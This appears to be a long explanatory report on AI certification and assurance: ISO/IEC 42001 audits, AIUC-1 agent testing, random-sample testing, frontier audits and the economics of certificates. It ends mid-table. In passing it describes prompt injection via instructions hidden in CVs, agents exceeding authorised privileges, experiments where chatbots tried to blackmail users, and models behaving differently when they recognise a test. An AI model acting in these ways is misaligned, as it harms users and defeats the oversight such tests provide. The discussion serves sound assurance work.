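The auditor never has to run the hiring tool and compare its error rate with a required figure, because ISO/IEC 42001 contains no such figure. The reference controls cover testing, so the auditor will normally check that the vendor tested its system as planned. Anthropic (2025), for instance, lists "rigorous testing and monitoring" among the elements of its certified management system. An auditor can confirm that Anthropic tests its models without judging whether the results are good enough.

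This can produce odd verdicts. For example, two vendors might both measure the gap between the rates at which their tools shortlist men and women. The first accepts a gap of up to 15 percentage points, measures 12, records the result and has a manager sign it off. The second sets its limit at 5 points, measures 7 and releases the tool anyway, without recording why. Only the second vendor gets a nonconformity, although its tool has the smaller gap. The vendor's policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, and the audit team must know the law on AI, so the team should object to a limit that plainly conflicts with discrimination law, but a lax limit can still be lawful.

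Sources written for different purposes agree on this reading of the standard. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the certificate as evidence of a documented, audited process for handling AI risks, which does not establish that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), which covers AI in physical machines such as robotaxis, accepts the same limit, so it leaves the auditor's finding unchanged and adds a separate diagnosis of the machine's technical security. EY CertifyPoint's *CSA STAR certification*, which AWS holds under a cloud security scheme, disclaims "any form of assurance on the performance of the organization" because the assessment relies on samples.

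The auditor may not see everything. Before the audit, the certifier must ask the client what information it will withhold as confidential. ISO/IEC 42006 lists source code and raw data among its examples. The certifier then decides whether it can audit adequately without the withheld information. If it can't, the audit must wait until the client grants access.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that an ISO/IEC 42001 audit establishes whether management processes exist but does not address whether staff understand what they are building. The standard has a clause on competence, but a well-qualified engineer can still approve code that no human has read, and an auditor who samples the approvals will find them all signed. Bodkin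 and colleagues propose that the people responsible for a piece of work should have to explain it to an independent auditor without help from AI, and that development of that piece should stop if they cannot. They know of no published assurance scheme for the most advanced AI that requires this.

The AIQI Consortium says a new firm may be able to get certified before it is fully operational, as long as it can show that its procedures, policies and governance are in place. Such a certificate could not be based on any record of how the firm's AI behaves in use.

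### When the certificate leaves out the product

The applicant sets the scope of the audit. ISO/IEC 42001 allows a single department to count as the organisation, as the AIQI Consortium confirms. "Top management" then means the people who run that department.

Suppose the hiring vendor also sells a chatbot that answers employees' questions about holiday pay. The chatbot carries little risk and its team keeps good records, so the vendor has that team certified first. It then truthfully announces that it holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and puts the certifier's logo on its home page. An employer sees the logo and buys the vendor's tool for ranking applicants, even though a different team built that tool and no auditor has examined how they built it.

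Certificates vary considerably in scope. When AWS announced its certification in November 2024, it named four services: Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. Customers of other AWS services have to check the certificate, which lists the services it covers, according to AWS's *ISO 42001 FAQs*. Bodkin and colleagues report that Anthropic's and OpenAI's certificates cover model development as well as products. Anthropic mentions its certificate on a help page about its commercial products and has a separate page for consumer products, so customers who want to know the exact scope should ask for the certificate.

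A firm may reasonably limit certification to one team while it tries out the management system, then extend it to the rest. But its announcement is misleading if it implies that the certificate covers more of the firm than it does.

Even a certificate that names the right product does not show which controls the vendor left out. That information is in the statement of applicability. *SECure* (2020), a proposal for a social and environmental certificate for AI, said that companies display certification marks widely while these statements are hard to obtain, and suggested building the statement into the certificate. ISO/IEC 42006 partly addresses this by requiring the certificate to identify the version of the statement it is based on, so a buyer at least knows which document to ask for.

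ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. The hiring vendor may therefore advertise a certified management system but may not label the hiring tool as certified. Everyday usage does not always make this distinction. Help Net Security, for example, reports that Copilot itself has been "recertified".

### The case for certifying the organisation

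Defenders of the standard can reply that, because it sets no performance figure, it can serve a hospital that uses a diagnostic tool, a bank that scores loans and a company that trains language models. A fixed figure would become outdated quickly, whereas a duty to set and review criteria can still apply when the technology changes. A common text also helps firms that sell abroad. India, for example, adopted the standard word for word in 2024, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2024).

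A management system also applies to future products. A certificate for version 3 of the hiring tool gives a buyer little information about version 4, but a vendor whose procedures require a bias check before every release has to check version 4 too. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) makes a similar argument about red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. If a company writes red teaming into its management system, the practice can survive staff and product changes, but it might otherwise depend on one enthusiast. How much this protects users depends on the quality of the check. The AIQI Consortium acknowledges that no widely adopted standard fully covers how to keep a model's performance consistent through retraining, so vendors and auditors have little guidance on a problem that products like steel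 bolts don't have.

The most persuasive argument is that someone at the vendor must take responsibility before anything goes wrong, by approving the plan for dealing with risks and accepting the risks that remain. A manager who must sign off on a 12-point gap may ask for a better tool. If applicants later complain, an investigator can find out what the vendor knew and who accepted the risk. Under ISO/IEC 42006, audit teams are expected to be able to trace signs of serious harm back to the part of the management system that failed.

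These are reasons to expect a treatment effect, but they don't measure one. ISO/IEC 42001 is too new to have a long record, so the closest evidence comes from older management-system standards such as ISO 9001. Any measurement will also have to account for changes in who applies. Sigman reports that Microsoft requires the certificate from suppliers with certain high-risk uses of AI, and this requirement should weaken the selection effect.

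### Who checks the certifiers

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds rules for AI to the general ones in ISO/IEC 17021-1. Many of the added rules protect the certifier's independence. A certifier may not advise its certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and it may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name. It also may not outsource the certification work. Its staff may teach public courses if they stick to generic material. During an audit, it may point out where a client could improve but may not recommend a particular solution.

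To be considered competent, an auditor needs a university-level education or the equivalent, four years of work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI, 24 hours of audit training and some experience of auditing other management systems. One year is not much for someone who will audit a company that trains advanced models. The standard partly makes up for this by judging many skills across the team, so that one member can supply what another lacks. During a transition period of up to two years after 2025, a team leader may count three information security audits in place of the three AI audits otherwise required.

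Accreditation bodies check that certifiers follow such rules. According to Sigman, they watch an audit and review the certifier's procedures every year. The American accreditor, the ANSI National Accreditation Board, now lists ISO/IEC 42006 among its requirements. It accredited Schellman before that standard existed, and AWS and Anthropic announced their accredited certificates before July 2025.

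In Britain, UKAS ran an accreditation pilot in which its assessors watched audits in the UK, the United States, China and India. According to UKAS, seven certifiers were close to finishing by September 2025 and twelve more had applied. BSI (2025) announced on 17 November that it had become the first to gain UKAS accreditation. It also holds Dutch accreditation. Not every certificate comes from an accredited certifier. Sigman recalls an organisation that claimed to have the first ISO/IEC 42001 certificate before the final draft of the standard had been released.

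Accreditation reduces the risk that a certifier is incompetent or too close to its client, but it does not add a test of the AI. Buyers who want an outsider to test the hiring tool itself need another kind of scheme, such as AIUC-1.

### The UK's plan for the assurance market

The UK government has looked at the same problem for everyone who sells checks on AI. Its 2025 roadmap starts from the concern that buyers cannot tell how good these services are. *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), from the chartered accountants' institute ICAEW, describes the options the government weighed.

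| Option | Who or what earns the credential | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | Individual assurers | Firms can show that their staff are qualified, and assurers get a career path | Training providers would have to enter the market, and the field may be changing too fast for a regulated profession |
| Process certification | A particular method, such as a bias audit | It would quickly make methods more consistent | It can be slow and costly, especially for small firms, and the methods may soon be out of date |
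| Accreditation | The assurance firm | UKAS would vouch for the firm's competence and impartiality | The standards it relies on are few and limited in scope |

The government decided to start with the people who carry out AI assurance, partly because process certification and accreditation both depend on technical standards that are still immature. It also thought that a regulator and a binding professional standard might be premature, so it began with preparatory work. techUK's *Department for Science, Technology and Innovation launches trusted third party AI assurance*, a summary by the technology industry's trade body, lists the first year's tasks as a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and requirements for access to information.

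Assurers need access to information as much as they need skill, because even an excellent assurer can do little with a system it is not allowed to examine. The roadmap's examples of what they need include a system's inputs and outputs, its algorithm and parameters, and the arrangements for overseeing and changing it. This is much more than the management documents that an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor reads in stage 1.

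The consortium assigned this work started in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS, the professional body for information technology, leads it, and its members include UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* divides the work into five strands, each with a first-year deliverable, so the code and the skills framework should appear by about the middle of 2027. The roadmap also promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, with a first round of applications in spring 2026.

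PECB (2026), a private company, already certifies ISO/IEC 42001 auditors and the people who set up such management systems, and it gained UKAS accreditation for this in August. The government's code will be voluntary, and BCS says assurers will probably use a professional register to show that they follow it. The consortium has yet to advise on whether the profession should also certify its members.

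## Schemes that test the AI system itself

An auditor can certify the hiring vendor under ISO/IEC 42001 without running the hiring tool. Some other schemes require someone to run the system and record what it does. One is AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence, using tools such as email, databases and payment software.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. It planned from the start to offer a standard, audits and insurance together (Goldman, 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*).

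If the hiring vendor turns its ranking tool into an agent that reads applications, writes to candidates and books interviews, the agent could do harm that a ranking could not, such as sending one applicant's medical details to another or promising somebody a job. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from a company that makes customer service agents, lists candidate-scoring and interview agents among the systems that AIUC-1 may cover.

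### What AIUC-1 requires

The July 2026 release has 51 requirements in six areas. AIUC attached them to its *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally.

| Area | Number of requirements | Example | Tests by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Limit the agent's access to data according to its task and user | None |
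| Security | 10 | Stop the agent from exceeding its authorised privileges | Resistance to attacks |
| Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful outputs, including biased ones | Harmful outputs, outputs outside the agent's purpose, other high-risk outputs that the vendor has defined |
| Reliability | 4 | Prevent invented answers | Invented answers, unsafe use of tools |
| Accountability | 15 | Have a plan for security breaches, with named people in charge | None |
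| Society | 2 | Have guardrails against use in cyberattacks | None |

Only six of the 51 requirements call for tests by outsiders. Most of the others concern safeguards, policies and records, so much of the certificate rests on process evidence, though about a particular agent rather than the whole organisation. Some requirements are optional, including flagging high-risk outputs for human review and letting users intervene in real time. For the two requirements on harm to society, a vendor may "implement or document" its guardrails.

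For the hiring agent, the most important of these harms is probably bias. AIUC-1 treats bias as one kind of harmful output, along with angry replies, offensive content and deception. A tester can recognise an offensive email by reading it. But if the agent shortlists 40% of men and 28% of equally qualified women, each decision may look reasonable on its own, and the gap appears only when someone compares hundreds of applications. If the vendor chooses to add this gap to its own list of high-risk outputs, outsiders must test for it every three months. Otherwise, a test that examines one reply at a time could miss it.

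None of the 51 requirements sets a maximum failure rate. AIUC co-founder Rune Kvist gave a reason in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast whose host had invested in the company. He said hospitals and retailers accept different risks, so the standard relies a good deal on disclosure and leaves the judgement to the buyer. Unless AIUC applies its own limit when it issues certificates, two certified agents could have very different failure rates, and a buyer would have to compare their reports.

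### How the tests work

AIUC starts from a database of AI failures. In one, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy. Others are more speculative, such as experiments in which chatbots tried to blackmail users. The company uses these cases to work out which harms to look for and which kinds of attack could cause them, then builds test scenarios. Schellman, the first audit firm to work with AIUC, puts the number of scenarios in the thousands. Mindgard, which sells similar testing, gives a figure of more than 5,000 in *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) but points out that many are variants of the same attack. A large number of scenarios is of little use if few involve the tools the agent has.

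An example in AIUC's submission shows how the tests fit with the other evidence. An agent that handles payments might issue a refund it has no authority to give. The vendor has to restrict the agent to approved tools, limit the rate or value of its transactions, and log what it does. The vendor may also require a person to approve sensitive actions as a supplementary control. An auditor can check all this from configurations and logs. A tester then tries to make the agent break its limits. If the attempt succeeds, the report should record the failure, the repair and the result of a second test.

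AIUC usually tests in several rounds. According to Kvist, an agent may fail against up to 25% of attacks of certain kinds in the first round, and the failure rate often falls by 90% after repairs. This suggests that seeking certification improves the agent, because the vendor finds and fixes faults along the way. But the figures come from a founder of the company, have no comparison group, and measure behaviour in tests rather than in actual use. If later rounds reuse the earlier attacks, some of the improvement may be specific to those attacks.

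Suppose the failure rate does fall from 25% to 2.5%, and that each attempt is independent of the others. The repairs would then cut an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts from 94% to 22%, but an attacker with a hundred attempts would still have a 92% chance. Whether 2.5% is good enough depends on how many attempts an attacker can make before the vendor notices.

Real attackers also learn from failed attempts. The interviewer raised this with the founders, citing *The Attacker Moves Second*, a study in which human attackers eventually got past every defence. Kvist replied that AIUC adds new incidents and research to its tests each quarter, and that when to stop testing is a judgement about cost and confidence, as in ordinary cybersecurity. Some AI models also behave differently when they recognise a test, and adding more scenarios won't fix that by itself.

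### The auditor, the certificate and the badge

*What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes the process from the perspective of Schellman, which earns money from these audits. The vendor and the assessors first agree which agents to cover. AIUC then looks for gaps in the vendor's safeguards and documents, and works with the vendor to close them. Next, AIUC tests the agents, and finally the auditor checks the evidence against the standard. The whole process takes most organisations four to eight weeks.

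The auditor therefore does not run the main tests. AIUC runs them, reviews the auditor's material and issues the certificate. The auditor's part is still more technical than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit has to be. According to Sensiba, an American accounting firm with provisional accreditation for AIUC-1, auditors must review the agent's production code, its configuration and its logs. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* calls its own part an "Operational Controls Audit", which covers governance, policies, processes and controls. (BSI also brought out AI schemes of its own in October 2026.)

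AIUC itself accredits the auditors, whereas separate bodies such as UKAS do this under ISO/IEC 42001. AIUC also helps a vendor fill the gaps and then decides whether the vendor passes, which comes close to the advising that ISO/IEC 42006 forbids. This help may well make the agent safer, since a tester who finds a fault often knows how to repair it, but it also means that AIUC partly judges the results of its own advice.

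Vendors pay AIUC an annual fee. Kvist agreed that prices range from five to six figures, presumably in dollars, depending mainly on the product's size and risks. One large customer needed only a few hours from its engineers or security team, while a customer with two or three employees needed far more help.

A successful vendor receives an audit report, a certificate and a badge for its website and sales material. The certificate lasts twelve months but stays valid only if the vendor has the agent tested at least every three months. Fin advises buyers to ask for the report as well as the badge, because the certificate normally covers particular products and the standard changes every quarter. It also says that certification does not guarantee safety.

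A public register can leave out most of what a buyer needs. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Ada* (2025), for example, records that Ada, which makes customer service agents, holds a certificate for AIUC-1, version 1.0. The entry was created or renewed on 22 July 2025 and gives no model version, list of tools or test results. The certificate lasts twelve months, so a buyer who finds the entry more than a year later cannot tell from it whether the certificate is still in force.

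It is also unclear what happens to a vendor that fails a quarterly test. Mindgard found no published grace period or procedure for repairs. A buyer can first check AIUC's public page on recertification, but a contract that depends on the certificate should specify what happens if the vendor fails a test.

New certificates continue to appear. CPA Practice Advisor (2026) reports one in May for Fieldguide, whose agents help accountants with audits, and another on 18 November for BlackLine, which makes software for finance departments.

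### One company in four roles

AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance for agents. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, thinks this arrangement raises the most serious question about the scheme, and cites the security researcher Zack Korman, who sees a conflict of interest at every step. A company that earns fees from certificates has a reason to write requirements vendors can meet and run tests they can pass. If it also sells insurance, the certificates help it find insurance customers.

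Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings became too generous. Under AIUC-1, vendors pay for their certificates and choose both their auditors and which agent to submit. Auditors who want repeat business have a reason to be less thorough, but so does any assessor paid by its client, including an ISO/IEC 42001 certifier.

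AIUC's founders argue that insurance makes their case different from that of the rating agencies, which did not have to pay when a highly rated bond failed. AIUC would lose money if the agents it had certified caused large losses, so it should want the tests to be strict. Kvist's preferred precedent is UL, the American laboratory whose mark appears on electrical goods. Insurers funded it because badly made electrical equipment was burning down houses they had insured.

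The UL precedent only partly fits AIUC, because insurers provided UL's early funding, while vendors pay AIUC's certification fees. AIUC also does not bear the insured losses directly. Rajiv Dattani, another founder, said in The Cognitive Revolution that it would be a managing general agent, a business that designs and prices policies while an insurer funds the claims. The insurers would pay AIUC according to the profit on those policies, so if losses were large, AIUC would get much less, or nothing.

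The strength of this incentive depends on how AIUC's insurance income compares with its certification fees. As an invented example, suppose a vendor with a weak agent pays $60,000 for certification and $50,000 for a policy, and AIUC gets 20% of the total profit on all its policies. If the agent causes $60,000 in claims, the policy loses $10,000 and AIUC's share of the profit falls by $2,000. Before its own costs, AIUC is still $58,000 better off than if it had turned the vendor away. One enormous claim would change this result, but the example shows why a claim that AIUC has "skin in the game" should include how much it stands to lose.

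Kvist's second, stronger argument was that if losses were high, insurers would stop working with AIUC and it would go out of business. That risk could outweigh any single fee. But it would take time, because claims have to arrive first and insurers then have to trace them to poor certification. Meanwhile, AIUC could earn fees on thousands of new tests.

The incentive also applies to only some agents and some harms. According to Mindgard, the certificate and the insurance are separate products, so AIUC can certify an agent whose vendor never buys a policy. An insurer loses money when someone makes a claim the policy covers. If the hiring agent rejects good candidates because of their age, most of them will never find out, and the insurer will pay nothing.

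Still, the insurance could eventually supply evidence about outcomes, which certification schemes usually lack. At present, the founders want insurers to use the test results in place of a history of losses, which hardly exists for AI agents. An insurer can take the frequency of a failure from the tests and estimate what each failure would cost. Once enough policies have run for a few years, the insurer could check whether agents with better test results had fewer and smaller claims. That evidence would be more valuable than many additional test scenarios, at least for harms that lead to claims.

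The accountants' body AICPA may give the scheme some of the outside authority it has lacked. AICPA governs SOC 2, the report that many software companies use to show customers how they manage security. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reported in October that AICPA had joined AIUC in offering an assurance certification for AI systems and agents. How much this helps with the conflict depends on whether anybody other than AIUC now sets the requirements, runs the tests or can refuse a certificate.

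AIUC acknowledges a commercial interest in third-party assurance. In its submission to the regulators, it also warns that relying on a few assessors or testing methods can spread "correlated false confidence". This would happen if AIUC-1 became the standard certificate and its tests missed a kind of failure.

### Random samples and other approaches

TÜV Austria, a testing and certification company, developed its TRUSTED AI scheme with researchers at Johannes Kepler University Linz. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter et al., 2021) sets out the scheme's audit catalogue, which covers software security, data quality, data protection, ethics and how well the system works. The catalogue at first applied only to low-risk uses of supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples.

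Nessler, Doms and Hochreiter explain the reasoning behind the performance tests in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023). They say an assessor needs an exact definition of where the system will work, a minimum performance that reflects the risk, and a test on cases drawn independently and at random from that setting. They argue that an assessment without such a test creates an illusion of trust.

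Suppose the hiring tool may misjudge at most 5% of applications, and an assessor tests it on 1,000 drawn at random from those that employers actually receive. The tool gets 40 wrong, which is 4%, but it does not pass, because with a sample of that size the true error rate could still be slightly above 5% at the usual 95% confidence level. If the assessor draws 2,000 applications and the tool gets 80 wrong, the error rate in the sample is still 4%, but the larger sample lowers the upper limit on the true rate to about 4.8%, so the tool passes.

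AIUC's scenarios do not support this kind of claim because AIUC chooses them to be difficult. An agent that fails 2.5% of the test attacks might fail far less often in ordinary use and far more often against a determined attacker. A random sample, however, can miss rare attacks. If one application in a million contains hidden instructions to the agent, a sample of 2,000 will almost certainly include none. A vendor whose agent reads documents from strangers therefore needs both kinds of test.

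Three other schemes focus less on testing performance. CertifAIEd, from the engineers' association IEEE, assesses the ethics of an AI product. The Swiss Digital Trust Label, which the Swiss Digital Initiative launched in 2022, is for consumers and covers digital services whether or not they use AI. Singapore's AI Verify is a testing framework with free software that companies can run on their own systems.

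| Scheme | What it assesses | Evidence | Pass mark | Assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | A particular AI agent | Attack scenarios, code, configuration, logs, policies | No maximum failure rate in the requirements | AIUC tests; an auditor that AIUC has accredited reviews the controls |
| TRUSTED AI | A particular machine-learning application | Tests on random samples, audit of development, data and ethics | A minimum performance set for the application and its risk | TÜV Austria |
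| IEEE CertifAIEd | An AI product or service | Evidence on transparency, accountability, bias and privacy | Criteria that depend on the product's ethical risks | An assessor that IEEE has authorised |
| Digital Trust Label | A digital service, such as an app | Audit against 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users | The criteria, with no general figure for AI accuracy | An independent auditor |
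| AI Verify | An AI system | Software tests of fairness, robustness and explainability, plus process checks | None | Usually the company itself |

TRUSTED AI comes closest to what a buyer of the hiring tool wants, because it ties the certificate to a required level of performance in a defined setting. Its weakness is the cost of drawing a proper sample and finding the right answer for each case. In hiring, people may not agree on who deserved an interview.

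AI Verify has no pass mark and awards no certificate, so there is nothing to revoke. The company gets a report on the system as it was when the tests ran, which it can share with buyers. The Swiss label lasts three years, with checks in between, while AIUC-1 lasts twelve months. Three years is a very long time for an AI model, though it may suit a website's privacy settings.

### When the certified agent changes

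Vendors often change their agents between tests, and other companies sometimes do too, for example when the supplier of the underlying model releases a new version. AIUC's submission lists many changes that should lead a bank to reassess an agent, including a new model, new instructions, more tools or permissions, different data, a new group of customers and a new intended use. It also lists events outside the agent, such as a serious incident or a new kind of attack.

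AIUC recommends that the organisation work out which risks, safeguards and tests a change affects and repeat only the affected parts of the assessment, provided it can show that the change did not affect the rest. For the hiring agent, this might look as follows.

| Change | Example | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The vendor switches to a newer language model | Nearly everything, because any behaviour may have changed |
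| Tools | The agent gains access to salary records | Leaks of personal data and unauthorised actions |
| Use | An employer starts using the agent to decide whom to dismiss | Bias, accuracy and human review, for a different group of people and a graver decision |
| Threat | Applicants learn to hide instructions in their CVs | Resistance to attacks, even though the agent is the same |

It is difficult to show that a change to one part of an AI system has not affected the rest. In ordinary software, an engineer can often trace which parts depend on which. But a small change to a language model's instructions can alter its answers on unrelated subjects, so a vendor that retests only the obvious part risks missing other effects. A sensible compromise would be to run a brief general test after every change and a thorough test of the parts most likely to be affected.

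AIUC-1 largely relies on the vendor to manage changes between quarterly tests. The vendor must document which changes need formal approval and test those internally before release. A vendor that updates its agent every week and doesn't class the updates as needing approval could release about thirteen versions to customers between two outside tests. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

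A further problem is that customers may introduce new uses without telling the vendor. AIUC argues in its submission that a supplier's certificate cannot by itself show that a bank has configured an agent properly. The same argument applies to an AIUC-1 certificate for a product that many customers set up in different ways. Kvist said that AIUC was experimenting with certificates for an agent as used by one customer. That would give the customer much better evidence, but it would require another assessment for every deployment.

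ISO/IEC DIS 42007, the draft guidance for people who design AI schemes, is relevant to several of these problems. Ada's register entry has little of the information that the 2024 working draft called for on a certificate, such as the system's intended uses and an expiry date. AIUC-1 would also need to set maximum failure rates to follow ISO's advice on writing requirements as results with limits. The working draft did not settle when updates turn a certified system into a different one. AIUC's list of the kinds of change to look for gives scheme designers a usable starting point, but someone still has to decide how large a change must be before it cancels the certificate.

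A scheme designer could settle this in the certificate itself, which would name the model version, tools and permitted uses, list the changes that suspend certification, and require the vendor to report those changes within a few days. The public register would then show the certificate as "suspended" until the new tests were complete. Vendors would dislike this because they could lose their badge for a week after an ordinary upgrade. Without such a rule, though, they would keep the badge even as the product changed.

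### Assessing the leading developers

The companies that train the most capable models are harder to assess. Some of the risks arise inside the company before there is a product to certify, so testing the finished chatbot would miss many of them. The evidence also includes trade secrets and models that the public cannot use.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to describe how thorough an outside audit of a frontier AI company is. The levels measure how much confidence the audit can justify, so a high level does not mean that the company is safe. An AAL-4 audit could find with high confidence that the company's safeguards are poor.

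AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems. At AAL-4, verification is continuous and must work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. As the levels rise, auditors need deeper access to non-public information and rely less on the company's own account. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for developers of advanced AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of those developers.

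Suppose a developer says that it tests every model for dangerous biological knowledge before its staff can use it. An auditor on a short visit could read the test report for one model and run some tests on it. To rule out that the company had secretly used an untested model, the auditor would need records of all its large training runs and some way to know that the records were complete. This check is far more intrusive and cannot be finished in a visit.

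Two developers have since given assessors internal access. On 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its employees'. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

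OpenAI followed in mid-November, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded assessors | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce, Goodfire |
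| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Company's power over reports | Can require narrow redactions, cannot veto | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

A bank cannot remove its examiners, because the law requires them, whereas both AI companies agreed to these arrangements voluntarily. Employee-like access is also not the same as AAL-4, because an employee can read many documents and still not know about a project that the company has kept from most of its staff. But it lets an assessor notice something that nobody thought to include in the scope, which a tester with a list of 5,000 scenarios and no access to the building is unlikely to do.

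An assessor's right to publish matters about as much as its access to the system. If a company could veto reports, readers would see only the favourable ones and could learn little from them. Redaction is a smaller problem when the assessor can say that a passage is missing and roughly what it concerned. Delaying a routine finding can be harmless, but delaying a warning about a model that the company is about to release could make the warning too late to be useful.

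These assessments produce reports rather than marks that either company could display on its website. A buyer who wants to know whether the hiring agent's underlying model is safe has to read those reports, including the parts about what the assessors could not check.

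## Arguments from theory: when a mark carries information

Nobody yet knows how often the schemes described so far pass unsafe systems. Economic theory can show what would make that rate high or low, but not what the rate is.

The theory starts with *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), which showed how trade can collapse when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. (A "lemon" is American slang for a bad car.) In a rough dollar version of its example, used cars are worth between $0 and $20,000 to their owners, spread evenly, and each is worth 50% more to a buyer. Every car should therefore be sold. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so all of them sell at one price. At $20,000 every owner wants to sell, but the average car is worth only $15,000 to a buyer, so nobody buys. At $15,000 the owners of the best quarter of the cars keep them, and the average car still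 for sale is worth only $11,250 to a buyer. The same thing happens at every lower price, so no cars are sold.

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument to AI. A vendor that pays for safety teams and outside testing cannot charge more for its product if buyers can't distinguish it from a rival that only claims to do so. In the used-car example, the quality of each car is fixed, but an AI vendor that gets no reward for fairness can stop paying for it.

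The vendor could publish its own test results, but this would put it at a disadvantage. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that a company that documents its system's weaknesses reveals them to regulators, competitors and people who might sue, while a rival that keeps quiet does not.

Akerlof lists several other remedies, including guarantees, brand names and licences. Guarantees and brand names work for cars because an owner notices when the car breaks down, and can then use the guarantee or buy elsewhere next time. An employer, however, may never notice that its hiring tool has been turning away good older applicants, so neither remedy puts much pressure on the vendor to fix this fault. The remaining option is some form of outside check.

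### When a certificate separates safe developers from unsafe ones

A certificate helps buyers only if developers of unsafe systems cannot get it or do not find it worth getting. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) worked out this condition for job applicants. In his example, an employer can see how much education people have but not how productive they are. The employer pays a wage of 2 to anyone with enough education and 1 to everyone else. Each unit of education costs 1, in money, time or effort, for less productive workers and half as much for more productive workers.

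If the employer asks for 1.5 units of education, the less productive workers would have to spend 1.5 to raise their wage by 1, so they don't get the education. The more productive workers spend 0.75 for the same raise and gain 0.25. The employer then finds that educated workers are more productive, even though in this example education has taught them nothing useful. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units has the same effect. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice, and the employer would learn nothing from it.

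Now suppose an AI safety certificate is worth 100 to the developer that holds it, because it brings in extra sales.

| Cost to a safe developer | Cost to an unsafe developer | Gain to the safe developer | Gain to the unsafe developer | Who applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 140 | 40 | −40 | Only the safe developer |
| 60 | 70 | 40 | 30 | Both |

With costs of 60 and 140, a buyer who sees the certificate knows that the developer is safe. If the costs are 60 and 70, both developers get certified, so the buyer learns nothing from the certificate. Both may still have to keep paying for certificates, because buyers would be suspicious of a developer without one.

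The separation also depends on the certificate being worth 100. If large customers start to require it and its value rises to 150, an unsafe developer gains 10 by spending 140 to get it. If the developer spends the extra 80 on repairing its system, the system becomes safe and the certificate is still accurate, but if it spends the 80 on hiding faults from the assessor, an unsafe system is certified.

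A check's pass rate also affects whether developers of unsafe tools apply. In the earlier example of 1,000 hiring tools, the strict check passed 15% of unsafe tools. If an attempt costs 20 and passing earns 100, the developer of an unsafe tool would earn only 15 per attempt on average, so it doesn't apply. The lenient check passed 60% of unsafe tools, so an attempt earns 60 on average and the developer applies. But if an attempt at the strict check costs only 10, the developer can profitably retry until its tool passes. A strict check therefore screens out few unsafe tools if retakes are cheap and unlimited.

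Paperwork tends to cost developers of safe and unsafe systems similar amounts, such as 60 and 70. A consultant needs about as long to write a bias policy for a biased tool as for a fair one, and a language model can draft either in minutes. The developer of the biased tool may have to pay a little more to explain away awkward results.

Some records are harder than others to produce without doing the work. If an auditor asks for dated bias reports on thirty releases, with the raw results attached, a developer that ran the checks already has them, but one that didn't would have to invent them and rely on several employees to keep quiet. A buyer will therefore probably learn more from an ISO/IEC 42001 audit that focuses on records like these than from one that focuses on policies.

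### Certifiers paid by the companies they certify

The arguments so far assume that the assessor applies the requirements honestly, but vendors usually choose and pay their certifiers. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) expect private certifiers to be at least slightly more lenient than government inspectors.

The theory of this problem is most developed for credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to default. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models a market in which a company issuing a bond sees the proposed rating before deciding whether to pay for it. If the company dislikes the rating, it can keep it private and try another agency. Some investors allow for this, while others take published ratings at face value.

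Shopping around makes a mark less informative even when every certifier is honest. Suppose several certifiers offer the strict check, which passes 90% of safe tools and 15% of unsafe ones, and that their mistakes are independent. Vendors try one certifier after another until they pass, and nobody hears about the failures. As before, 700 of the 1,000 tools are safe.

| Certifiers a vendor can try | Safe tools certified | Unsafe tools certified | Share of certified tools that are safe |
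|---|---|---|---|
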